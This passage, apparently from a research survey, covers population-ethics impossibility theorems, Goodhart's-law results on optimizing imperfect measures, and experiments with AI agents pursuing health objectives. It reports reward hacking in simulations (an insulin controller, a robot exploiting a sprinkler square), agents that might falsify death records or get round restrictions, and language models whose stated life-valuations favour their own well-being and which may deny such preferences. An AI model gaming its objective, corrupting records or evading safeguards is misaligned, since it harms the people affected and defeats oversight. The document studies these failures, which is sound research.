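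Broome also shows that a contradiction follows if creating a person is neutral in the sense that it leaves the world equally good. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child who will live 60 healthy years, or the same child with 80 healthy years. Both versions of the child's life would be as good as having no child, and therefore as good as each other, but 80 years is clearly better for the child. A defender of neutrality can reply that "neutral" means the outcomes can't be compared. This avoids the contradiction but leaves many choices unranked.

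Some people go further and claim that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Parfit (2016) objects that, on this view, a world in which everyone's life is full of suffering would be no worse than a world of different people who all have very good lives.

### Painless extinction

The philosopher Karl Popper suggested that ethics should aim at "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), replied by imagining a ruler with a weapon that can destroy humanity instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying of other causes, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. If reducing suffering were all that mattered, the ruler would have a duty to use it. The killing wouldn't even have to be painless, because a lifetime of toothache and illness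 is usually worse than being briefly stabbed.

Popper also had principles against tyranny and in favour of tolerance, which the ruler might violate. Smart answered that the main reason to oppose even a kind tyrant is that tyranny leads to misery in the long run, which cannot happen after extinction. An agent that put reducing suffering first would override the other principles anyway.

Knutsson's (2017) stronger reply is that the total view has the same problem. It implies that someone should kill everyone and replace them with other beings if doing so would raise total welfare even slightly. Knutsson finds this harder to accept than killing to reduce suffering, because killing to prevent harm, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, is among the least objectionable kinds of killing.

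Knutsson's reply works well in a debate about which theory is more plausible, but it doesn't make minimizing suffering a safer objective. It shows that maximizing total welfare is dangerous too. For example, suppose an agent is maximizing total QALYs over 240 years, with room for only one person at a time. Each person has a quality weight of 0.95 until age 40 and 0.75 from then until they die at 80. Three people in succession would have 68 QALYs each, for a total of 204. If the agent painlessly killed each person at 40 and replaced them with a newborn, six people would have 38 QALYs each, for a total of 228.

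A critical level would discourage this, because it would subtract a fixed amount from the total for each replacement. In this example, any critical level above 8 QALYs makes three full lives better than six half-lives.

Smart's objection applies most directly to a metric that counts only time spent in ill health, since painless extinction would reduce that to zero. The DALY also counts years lost to early death, so in the previous section extinction scored better than survival only over a long enough period.

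### Four conditions that cannot all hold

All these views have consequences that most people find hard to accept, and Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that this is not just bad luck. Any complete ranking of possible populations must violate at least one of several conditions that look obviously right. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets out the simplest of these theorems, which has four conditions:

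- Quality: some group of people who all have the same, very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members all have very low positive welfare.
- Dominance Addition: raising everyone's welfare and also adding people whose lives are worth living does not make a population worse.
- Inequality Aversion: for any group with high welfare and any two lower levels, there is some larger group at the lowest level such that putting everyone from both groups at the middle level would be at least as good.
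- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the second, the first is better.

To see why they conflict, suppose population P in the table satisfies the Quality condition and welfare levels 1, 2 and 3 are all very low. The number of worse-off people in Q is only an example, and the argument also works with any larger number Inequality Aversion might require.

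| Population | People and welfare |
|---|---|
| P | 10 billion at 100 |
| Q | 10 billion at 101 and 990 billion at 1 |
| R | 1 trillion at 2 |
| S | 1 trillion at 3 |

Going from P to Q makes the original 10 billion people slightly better off and adds 990 billion people whose lives are worth living. By Dominance Addition, Q is at least as good as P.

R has as many people as Q and the same total welfare, but everyone has an equal share. By Inequality Aversion, R is at least as good as Q. S is better than R by Egalitarian Dominance, because everyone in S has a welfare of 3 instead of 2. So S is better than P.

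But everyone in S has very low welfare, so the Quality condition implies that P is at least as good as S. The two conclusions contradict each other, so no complete and consistent ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

The total view violates the Quality condition, since S has three times as much welfare as P. The average view violates Dominance Addition, because average welfare falls from 100 in P to 2 in Q. A critical level of 10 also violates Dominance Addition, because the score falls from 900 billion to −8 trillion.

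A person-affecting agent that compared two options at a time, counting only people who exist in both, could end up back where it started. Suppose the original 10 billion people exist in populations P, Q, R and S, and the same other 990 billion exist in Q, R and S. Moving from P to Q benefits the original people. Moving from Q to R harms them as much as it benefits the others, so the agent is indifferent. Moving from R to S benefits everyone. Moving from S back to P benefits the original people enormously, and the 990 billion who would no longer exist don't count. The agent would accept every step and have no best option.

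### Which condition to give up

The most common reply is to drop the Quality condition and accept the repugnant conclusion. Michael Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) argues that every theory designed to avoid this conclusion has even more counterintuitive consequences. Zuber and colleagues, a group of 29 philosophers and economists, do not endorse the repugnant conclusion, but they agree that a theory can imply it and still be adequate.

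Members of the group give different reasons. Some think our intuitions about the repugnant conclusion are unreliable, since people cannot grasp very large numbers and may wrongly imagine that a life barely worth living is a bad one. Parfit disagreed about the numbers, arguing that we may be unable to picture a trillion people but can still understand the claim that no number of mediocre lives would be better than many very good ones. Yet he later wrote that "we cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible."

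Others in the group point out that no government could create a population large enough for the repugnant conclusion to apply, so theories that disagree about it may agree about every decision anyone actually faces. A health ministry therefore has good reason not to worry much. The argument is less reassuring about a powerful optimizer, which would search for ways to create such populations if its objective favoured them.

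Accepting the repugnant conclusion may not be enough to escape the problem. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) proves a stronger theorem that replaces the Quality condition with one that is harder to reject. The new condition is roughly a ban on what Arrhenius calls the very repugnant conclusion, in which a population of excellent lives is worse than one made up of people in terrible suffering and a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. The total view implies this conclusion too. For example, 10 billion people with 80 QALYs each have a total of 800 billion. A billion people with −20 QALYs each and a trillion babies who each live one healthy year have a total of 980 billion.

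Another option is to reject Inequality Aversion and hold that no number of small benefits can make up for the loss of an excellent life. Many people had the same reaction when Oregon's formula ranked capped teeth beside life-saving surgery. A metric that only adds up QALYs can't represent this view.

One could also give up the assumption that "at least as good as" is transitive, meaning that if S is at least as good as R and R is at least as good as Q, then S is at least as good as Q. Arrhenius replies that the theorems can be restated without transitivity, in terms of what someone ought to choose. The result is a situation in which every option is wrong.

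Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build a violation of one of these conditions into an AI system while people disagree so much about which to give up, and prefers objectives that leave some comparisons uncertain. But maximizing total QALYs violates the Quality condition, and minimizing total DALYs violates Dominance Addition. These violations may never matter when a hospital is choosing between treatments for its present patients. They start to matter when the agent can affect who is born, as health policy already does through fertility treatment, contraception and advice to delay pregnancy.

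## What theory says about optimizing an imperfect measure

The impossibility theorems of population ethics show how hard it is to choose a goal. Other theorems start from a goal that people already have and describe what happens when an agent optimizes an imperfect measure of it. These theorems reach different conclusions because they assume different flaws in the measure.

### Leaving something out

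*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world as a list of attributes that people value, such as safety and freedom. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point an agent can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and the agent's objective covers only some of the attributes.

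They prove that if the agent settles on a best-scoring state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest level. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective. That would raise the score, so the original state could not have been the best-scoring one.

Suppose a country has 100 units of money and labour to spend on preventing deaths and on freedom, which includes independent courts, private homes and the means to travel. With *d* units spent on preventing deaths and *f* on freedom, the value to its people is √*d* + √*f*, so each extra unit helps less than the one before. An agent scored only on the number of deaths takes over when the country is spending 36 units on each and leaving 28 idle.

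| State | Preventing deaths | Freedom | Value to the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 36 | 36 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Idle units go to preventing deaths | 64 | 36 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| Best state for the people | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| Fewest deaths | 100 | 0 | 10 + 0 = 10 |

If the agent uses the idle units first, everyone is better off for a while. After that, it can prevent more deaths only by allocating fewer units to freedom, and the country ends up worse off than it began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a simulated content recommender with four attributes. Whichever two attributes the objective included, the total value eventually dropped below its starting level.

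A second theorem assumes that any sufficiently large change to the world would be either impossible or very bad. Under that assumption, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimization eventually pushes the total value below any given level, whatever method the agent uses.

Neth argues that this condition is too weak, because the omitted attribute may not be able to fall far enough to do harm. If the country had started with 16 units on each, the value would have been 8, and ending with 10 would be an improvement even with no freedom. Neth also argues that the condition is too strong, because it excludes any scale with a limit on how bad things can be. The value in the table can never fall below zero, yet the agent still does harm.

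Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current state. When the condition holds, maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. It holds for the country that starts at 12, but not for the one that starts at 8. Minimizing deaths is therefore a more dangerous objective for a country that is already fairly safe and free than for one that has little of either.

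A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that some omitted attribute is above its minimum in every best possible state. When it holds, maximizing the proxy always misses the best outcome. In the table, the agent falls short by 4.1 units of value, which is also the most it would be worth giving up to find and pursue the true goal instead.

These results describe where optimization ends, not how fast it gets there. They also cover only objectives that leave something out. A proxy can include everything and still weight it wrongly, as an age-standardised death rate may do when it gives one death under 65 the same weight as three among older people. An omitted quality also doesn't always have to fall to its minimum. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports that Wang and Huang proved a milder result, that an agent optimizing a limited evaluation under-invests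 in the qualities the evaluation omits. This is closer to how a ministry neglects whatever its targets don't mention.

### When large errors are common

An objective can also include the right things but measure them badly. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat a measured score as the true benefit plus an error, and study what happens as an agent accepts only higher and higher scores. The outcome depends on the error's tails, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

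Suppose half the programmes on a donor's list avert 10 DALYs per $1,000 and the other half avert none. The donor sees only estimates, whose errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 5. The table gives the chance that a programme with a given estimate is effective, for three error distributions.

| Estimated DALYs averted per $1,000 | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
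|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 94% | 99% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 94% | 69% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 94% | 60% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 94% | 51% |

Under the normal distribution, huge errors are extremely rare. Under the exponential distribution, errors become rarer by the same proportion with each extra unit of size. Under the power law, here with the probability density of an error *x* proportional to 1/(5 + |*x*|)⁴, huge errors are uncommon but do happen. A good programme needs an error of 90 to get an estimate of 100, while a useless one needs an error of 100. Under the power law, the smaller error is only about 1.5 times as likely as the larger, so the estimate does little to distinguish the two programmes. The hundredfold mistake in the deworming estimate suggests that errors in real cost-effectiveness figures can be very large.

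The estimates in all three columns have a correlation of 0.71 with true benefit, so a donor could not tell from the correlation whether the highest estimates were trustworthy. As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top half of the options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Safely choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

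Some researchers call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is merely useless, as with exponential errors, and strong when it does harm, as with power-law errors. Even in the strong case, if the true benefit is bounded and the errors are independent of it, the expected benefit rises and then falls only to that of an option picked at random. That would waste a donor's money but wouldn't be a catastrophe. If true benefits have a heavier tail than the errors, the highest scores remain a good guide, because a very high estimate is then more likely to come from a very effective programme than from a very large error.

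Optimizing a measure can do unlimited harm when the measure's errors depend on the true outcome. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance everywhere, but have heavier tails where the true outcome is worse. As the agent selects for higher scores, the expected outcome gets worse without limit. Death records may be like this, since a disaster that kills many people can also stop the registry from working. An agent searching for the lowest recorded death count might choose a place where such a disaster has left nobody to record deaths.

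A simulation in the same paper shows how large the loss can be when an algorithm changes the people it serves. The measure underestimated how strongly past recommendations would shape users' preferences, though its correlation with the true goal was 0.8. Among 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one that scored highest on the measure achieved 986 on the true goal, while the best achieved 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say this simple example isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

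The model assumes that options arrive by chance, some with errors in their favor. That describes a donor choosing from a list of estimates better than it describes a very capable agent. An agent that designs its own options can create such errors, for instance by falsifying the records.

### How much an objective must specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. All the health metrics are of this type.

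One definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is the result of an agent acting without knowing anything about the world or what people want. For example, a robot controlled by a random, untrained program would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result of a highly capable agent pursuing an objective unrelated to what people want, which could rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. A result is catastrophic if it is worse than a chosen threshold between the two.

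Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's preferences that an objective must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$\text{bits needed} \ge \frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{b} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-b}\right]$$

Here *v* is the threshold, on a scale where the best outcome scores 1. The number *b* is the average result of optimizing an unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation. The number *p* is the highest chance that any particular outcome is attainable. The expression in brackets grows with the information needed to pick out an acceptable outcome. Dividing by *p* makes the result larger because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes are attainable, so the objective must identify many acceptable ones in case some are not.

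Suppose *v* is 0.5, *b* is 0.001 and *p* is one in a million. The expression in brackets is then about 4 bits, so the objective must contain at least 4 million bits. The new UK value set for QALYs has 3,125 weights between −0.567 and 1. Recorded to three decimal places, they contain at most about 33,000 bits, which is less than a hundredth of the information required under these invented values for *v*, *b* and *p*.

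The theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is tells you nothing about how good any other is. This is false of health, since a world in which everyone lives to 90 is about as good as one in which a single person lives to 91 and everyone else to 90. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group is equally good. In this version, *p* is the highest chance that any single group has of being attainable. They argue that *p* could still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

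This is the weakest part of the argument. There may be many ways to attain a broad group such as "most people are alive, healthy and free". If even one group were certain to be attainable, *p* would be 1 and the minimum would drop from 4 million bits to 4. Four bits might not be enough for safety, but the theorem would no longer show that a short objective must fail. How worrying the result is therefore depends on how finely human preferences divide up the possible futures.

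Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, some objective pursued with a limited amount of optimization does better than the uninformed agent, however little information designers can supply. The theorem does not identify the right amount or guarantee that a particular health metric would work, but it fits the experience of health agencies, which have often done good with crude metrics. In this model, catastrophe comes from an agent's competence, so an objective that is useful when a weak agent pursues it can be disastrous when a strong one does.

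### Does almost every goal lead to extinction?

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) formulate a more extreme hypothesis, Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, which states that pursuing almost any stated goal far enough would kill everyone. They take no position on whether it is true. The hypothesis concerns only the limit of extreme optimization, which may never be achievable.

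The argument they examine has four steps. First, any attempt to write down human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "alive" and "happy" are hard to define in physical terms. Second, an agent with a flawed goal has reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource. Third, enough disruption would kill people, because they depend on their bodies and environment. Fourth, restrictions would not stop a sufficiently powerful agent, because it could persuade people to act for it, build other agents, dismantle the safeguards or do something nobody had foreseen.

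An agent maximizing total QALYs has a strong reason to keep people alive, or at least to keep alive something that counts as a person. This may not protect people, because the definition would have gaps. If the objective counted completed health questionnaires, for example, an agent might find it easier to produce questionnaires than people.

Kovarik and colleagues ask what a mathematical model would need to test this argument. They compare the problem to testing the claim that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon can't test that claim, however exact its mathematics. Likewise, a model of extinction risk must allow humanity to die out and let the agent take apart almost anything. It must not treat concepts like "harm" as basic building blocks, and it must give the agent at least one realistic way around restrictions.

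The country with 100 units fails nearly all these tests. Freedom is a single number, nobody can go extinct, and the agent can only move units between two budgets. The example can show why an omitted good disappears but not whether people would survive. A model with all the necessary features might be too complicated to solve, and testing the hypothesis with real AI could require building the very systems that might be dangerous. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods could be unable to establish whether this kind of risk is real.

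Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that even an unprecedented disaster need not cause extinction, because people live in many places and circumstances and some might adapt. An argument that a disaster would cause extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. This is a good reason not to treat every failed metric as a threat to the species. For example, an agent that locked everyone in padded rooms to prevent accidents would do terrible harm without causing extinction.

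### Why the theorems may not apply

Many arguments about optimization assume that human values are fragile, meaning that maximizing a slightly altered version of them would produce a world with almost no value. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes this assumption as central to a core argument that AI is dangerous. The usual support for it is extremal Goodhart, the idea that two sets of values can agree in ordinary cases but diverge on the far stranger options a powerful agent would consider.

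The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that this argument is not airtight, because it leaves unexplained when or why the two sets of values would diverge. As stated, it also applies however small the difference between them is. People's values differ from one another too, so the same reasoning would suggest that almost anyone else's ideal future would be worthless to you. Carlsmith thinks many people, given that much power, would create a far better future than that. In his view, much of the danger comes from assuming that one agent has total control, which human societies try not to give to anybody.

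Carlsmith also gives an opposing example. Classical utilitarians, who want the most happiness, and negative utilitarians, who want the least suffering, agree about a great deal. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty.

QALYs and DALYs diverge in the same way, and a small change in α, in the formula that combines them, can reverse what the agent does. The person in the earlier example has 72 QALYs and a reference lifetime of 88 years. If α is 0.81, the critical level is 71.3 and the agent creates as many such people as it can. If α is 0.82, the critical level is 72.2 and the agent prevents them all from being born. By contrast, an agent maximizing total QALYs would probably behave much the same whether the weight for blindness were 0.80 or 0.81. Whether a small error is catastrophic depends on what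 it changes, and errors that affect who exists seem especially dangerous.

Another objection is that the theorems describe agents that maximize an objective, while training an AI system on an objective doesn't reliably produce such an agent. Maier, Maier and David (2025) give three reasons in *Take Goodhart Seriously*: the system may be unable to represent the ideal solution, its training data are finite, and training stops before finding the best result. They cite an image classifier that learned to associate insects with foliage and could fail to recognize them against other backgrounds.

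An AI trained to minimize deaths in hospital simulations might learn to recommend standard treatments and never consider tampering with the records. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a system whose training has ended isn't explicitly optimizing a consequentialist objective, though it might behave as if it were. So an AI trained on a metric won't necessarily take the action that scores best on it.

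Maier and colleagues see this as an additional danger, because a system that has not learned its objective may have learned something worse. They also argue that harmful over-optimization is plausibly the default, since the conditions for milder results are narrow. The theorems don't go that far. Not knowing how an error is distributed is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the error has heavy tails.

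*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues, more practically, that safety doesn't require goals we would be happy to see an AI optimize extremely hard, because nobody needs to build an AI that optimizes that hard. This is a strong reply to the claim that every useful AI must have perfect values, but it doesn't make any health metric safer for an agent that does maximize it.

### Missing from the score or counted against it

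An agent minimizing deaths over ten years takes away people's freedom only when doing so prevents deaths. If it could prevent every death by curing diseases and making cars safer, it would have no reason to lock anyone up. The harm occurs because the death count leaves out freedom, and protecting freedom can conflict with preventing deaths.

DALYs summed over all future people have a different flaw, which is that almost every birth increases the total. An agent minimizing that total would prefer a world with no people, even if it had unlimited resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the score rises with every valued thing the objective includes.

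One could call this an omission too, since the DALY gives no credit for the healthy years that new people live, and giving full credit for them would turn the metric into the QALY. The distinction still matters because the two flaws have different effects under weak optimization. The agent that ignored freedom improved the country at first and did harm only after it had used up the idle resources, whereas total DALYs can rank options wrongly from the start. Even a clinic treating one infertile couple would get the wrong answer if it counted their child's DALYs.

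The flaws also need different corrections. Adding a measure of freedom to the death count could stop the agent from sacrificing freedom, if the measure were good enough and had enough weight. Adding years of imprisonment to the DALY as another kind of loss would not prevent extinction, because a world without people would have no years of imprisonment to count.

Life expectancy has both flaws, so an agent that had to respect everyone's freedom could still raise it by paying poor couples not to have children.

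## Experiments with AI systems given health objectives

Researchers have tested some of these predictions by giving AI systems health objectives in simulations. Most of the systems learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. Several experiments used two rewards, a proxy for training and a "true" reward representing what people want, so that researchers could see whether the true reward rose or fell as the proxy reward increased.

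### A simulated epidemic and a simulated patient

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine proxy rewards in four simulated tasks, two of which concerned health. In one task, an agent managed a COVID-19 epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Each day it saw test results, but not the true number of infections, and chose whether to tighten, relax or keep the restrictions. The true reward combined public health, the economy and the political cost of restrictions. One proxy left out the political cost, and another gave health too little weight.

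Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy. A larger network can represent more complicated strategies, so they used size as a rough measure of optimizing power. When the proxy left out political cost, larger networks earned more proxy reward but less true reward, and true reward dropped suddenly above a certain network size. The larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before many people were visibly ill. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues argued that strict rules without clear signs of infection could cause unrest.

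This fits the theorem that optimization sacrifices whatever the objective omits, but the larger networks still did well on health and the economy. They lost points only for a political cost that the researchers had defined. A government might reasonably copy the strategy and put more effort into explaining it.

In the other health task, an agent gave insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes it chose the next dose based on the previous four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses. The proxy was a medical measure of the risk from unhealthy glucose levels, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment for a patient short of money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. An emergency visit cost $1,350 and a unit of insulin cost $0.32, so preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. Pan and colleagues calculated that the larger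 networks' treatment still cost more overall.

Most doctors would probably prefer that treatment. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, later used the same simulator with the roles reversed, making the patient's health the true reward and using a proxy that put the cost of insulin first. Reward hacking means doing well on a proxy and badly on the true reward, so whether an agent in this simulator is reward hacking depends on which measure the researchers treat as the true reward.

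Across all four tasks, larger networks earned less true reward with five of the nine proxies. Three of the four proxies that gave the right things the wrong weights did no harm, including the one that undervalued health in the epidemic. Three of the four that measured something different from the true goal did harm, as did one that monitored traffic on only part of a road. Leaving out part of the goal or measuring something else may therefore be more dangerous than getting the weights wrong, though a large enough error in a weight would also do harm. Nine proxies designed by the same team are too few to establish a rule.

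The proxy usually remained positively correlated with the true reward even after training, so a designer could not have relied on the correlation to reveal the problem. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad strategies by comparing each network's choices with those of a trusted network. In the epidemic task, their best detector had an 88% chance of rating a random bad strategy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Another had only a 45% chance, slightly worse than guessing. Both figures are based on only 13 strategies.

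### Too little insulin

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward when people or machines behave in the usual way. They say reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on such a proxy does worse on the true reward than the usual behaviour did. In the epidemic simulator, the usual behaviour imitated a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments had used. In the glucose simulator, it imitated a standard insulin controller.

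The table gives the true reward in each case. Scores closer to zero are better, and the two columns use different scales.

| Strategy | Epidemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual behaviour | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy with the best penalty for departing from usual behaviour | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −2.65 | −43.4 |

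With the proxy alone, the agent that controlled insulin scored about eight times worse than the standard controller. An agent that gives only slightly less insulin than usual at each moment can still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, because the effects accumulate.

This also explains why the type of penalty mattered. Penalizing unusual doses left the patient no better off than under the standard controller, while penalizing unusual combinations of glucose levels and doses achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the epidemic, the best penalty achieved only 21% of it, perhaps because a proxy that leaves out political cost gives the agent no reason to reduce it. These figures are optimistic because they come from the penalty strength that did best on the true reward, and a designer who could measure only the proxy would not know which strength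 that was.

The agents in these simulators could change only restrictions or insulin doses. They couldn't edit a death register, move sick people out of the country or prevent births, so nobody has yet tested the worst failures that the thought experiments predict. The experiments mainly show what happens to valuable things that the proxy omits or undervalues.

The closest test of falsified records is a small grid world used by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a robot waters tomatoes. One square contains a sprinkler, and a robot standing there perceives every tomato as watered, so the proxy rewarded the robot for standing in that square. After training on the proxy, the robot had a true score of 2.35, compared with 5.86 for the usual behaviour. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to use a misleading measurement when one is available. Because the designers put the sprinkler there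 on purpose, it doesn't show how easily an agent could find a way to corrupt a national register.

### Changing the weight on deaths

A pandemic study by Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, examined what happens when the objective itself changes. They used the AI Economist, a system for designing economic policy, to simulate COVID-19 in the United States. Each of the 50 states and Washington, D.C., chose how strict its restrictions were, and the federal government chose how much money to pay residents, up to $55 per person per day. Each government had the objective

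$$F = \alpha H + (1-\alpha)E$$

where *H* is a health index based on COVID-19 deaths, *E* is an economic index and α is the weight on health. (This α is unrelated to the one in the formula that combines QALYs and DALYs.) Both indices run from 0 to 1 between the results of the loosest and the strictest restrictions. Trott and colleagues set each government's starting α to the value at which its real policies scored best.

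With these weights, the trained governments imposed stricter rules than the real ones at first but relaxed them sooner. In the simulation, far fewer people died of COVID-19 than under the real policies, but average unemployment was higher. The federal government scored 4.7% higher, and 33 of the 51 state-level governments also scored higher. Federal payments averaged $35 billion, compared with $630 billion under the real policies.

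Trott and colleagues then quadrupled the weight that the federal government's objective placed on health relative to the economy. An α of 0.5, for example, would become 0.8. Average federal payments rose more than a hundredfold, from $35 billion to $4.4 trillion. The federal government in this model cannot close businesses itself, but its payments soften the effect of unemployment, which makes states more willing to impose restrictions.

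Each amount suits a different objective, so neither is a mistake by the optimizer. Data on deaths could not determine the right value of α, just as they could not determine the right age weights in a standardized death rate. A fourfold disagreement about the relative importance of health and the economy is not extreme, but here it changed the recommended spending by trillions of dollars.

The trained policies outperformed the real ones under most changes to the assumptions about unemployment and the spread of the virus. But the simulation also assumed that nobody could catch COVID-19 twice and that vaccines gave complete protection. The health index counted only deaths from COVID-19, so a death caused by delayed surgery would not have affected it.

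The trained states also moved strongly towards looser restrictions as time passed, independently of changes in infections or vaccinations. Trott and colleagues suggest that designers might reduce this dependence on elapsed time. It may arise partly because each training run lasted 540 days, so an infection near the end could cause a death too late to count.

### Learning from intensive-care records

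In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues used patient records to train a program called the AI Clinician. It recommended doses of intravenous fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its reward depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days later. In a separate group of patients, death rates were lowest among those whose doctors had happened to give the doses the program recommended.

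Critics argued that this was weak evidence that following the program would save lives. Doctors tend to give more drugs to sicker patients, so if the records don't fully capture how sick someone was, low doses will look safer than they are. Also, few patients receive exactly the sequence of treatments that a program would have chosen. If a patient's care involves 18 decisions and the doctor has a 70% chance of agreeing with the program on each, only 0.7¹⁸, or about 0.16%, of patients would receive the program's full treatment. An estimate that relies on those patients could depend on a handful of people even if the database contains thousands.

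The reward also has the same deadline problem as the transplant survival rate, since a patient who dies on day 91 counts as a success. But a program that learns only from old records has little chance to exploit this, because it can learn to copy ways of postponing deaths that doctors have already used but cannot try new ones.

### How language models trade lives

Language models usually receive their goals as written instructions rather than as a health metric to maximize. Researchers have tried to use models' choices between outcomes to infer how the models value lives.

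Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked models which of two states of the world they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and used the answers to estimate a numerical value, or utility, for each outcome. To compare different numbers of lives, they fitted a curve for each group of people:

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b$$

Here *N* is the number of people saved, and *a* and *b* are numbers estimated from the model's choices. If two countries have the same *a* but their *b* values differ by *d*, the exchange rate between lives in the two countries is e^(*d*/*a*), so small differences in utility can produce large exchange rates. With *a* = 1 and *d* = 2.3, one life in the favoured country is worth about 10 in the other. With *a* = 0.5, the same difference gives a rate of about 100.

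The exchange rates for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, implied that it would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. When Mazeika and colleagues used QALYs to measure well-being, the model valued its own well-being above a middle-class American's. They note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

The logarithm in the formula makes these preferences very different from those of an agent that minimizes deaths. Doubling the number of people saved always adds the same amount of utility, whether the number rises from one to two or from one million to two million. A model that maximized the expected value of this utility function would be indifferent between saving 1,000 people for certain and tossing a coin to save either one person or a million, because ½ ln 1 + ½ ln 1,000,000 = ln 1,000. The coin toss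 would save about 500 times as many people on average.

Mazeika and colleagues found that their results were stable when they translated the questions, added typos or relabelled the options. But they always made the model choose one of two outcomes. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of countries but allowed a neutral answer. GPT-4o then treated lives in different countries as equally valuable.

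Mazeika and colleagues could reply that the model has only learned that "neutral" is the acceptable answer. Some real decisions also don't allow a neutral answer, such as when a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it. Still, if the apparent preference disappears when the model can answer "neutral", the forced choices are poor evidence that it has a strong, settled view about whose life matters more.

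The wording of the question may also matter. Mazeika and colleagues described the two options as "observations about the state of the world", so a model might treat an option as news rather than as something it could bring about. News that ten people in a poor country had survived a terminal illness might suggest that health care there was improving. When one critic reworded the question, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker.

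Models other than GPT-4o also had unequal exchange rates. A replication published by Pirate Wires (2025) tested models available in October 2025 and compared people by race, sex and immigration status. Only Grok 4 Fast had roughly equal exchange rates between races and between sexes. The replication used a method similar to the original, so it doesn't resolve the objections to that method.

### The same model in a different task

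In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's values stay the same across different kinds of work. Five models chose between 50 outcomes, which included averting one death or adding one life-year in each of seven world regions. They chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task specified, and could reason before answering.

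The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between tasks. The average correlation between a model's rankings in different tasks was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Rankings among the outcomes about human life were less stable. The correlation between a model's two most different rankings of these outcomes was 0.42 for Qwen3-30B, but 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Exchange rates varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. The amount of money a model treated as equal to a life typically varied by a factor of 1.89. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing one death below preventing AI self-modification for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

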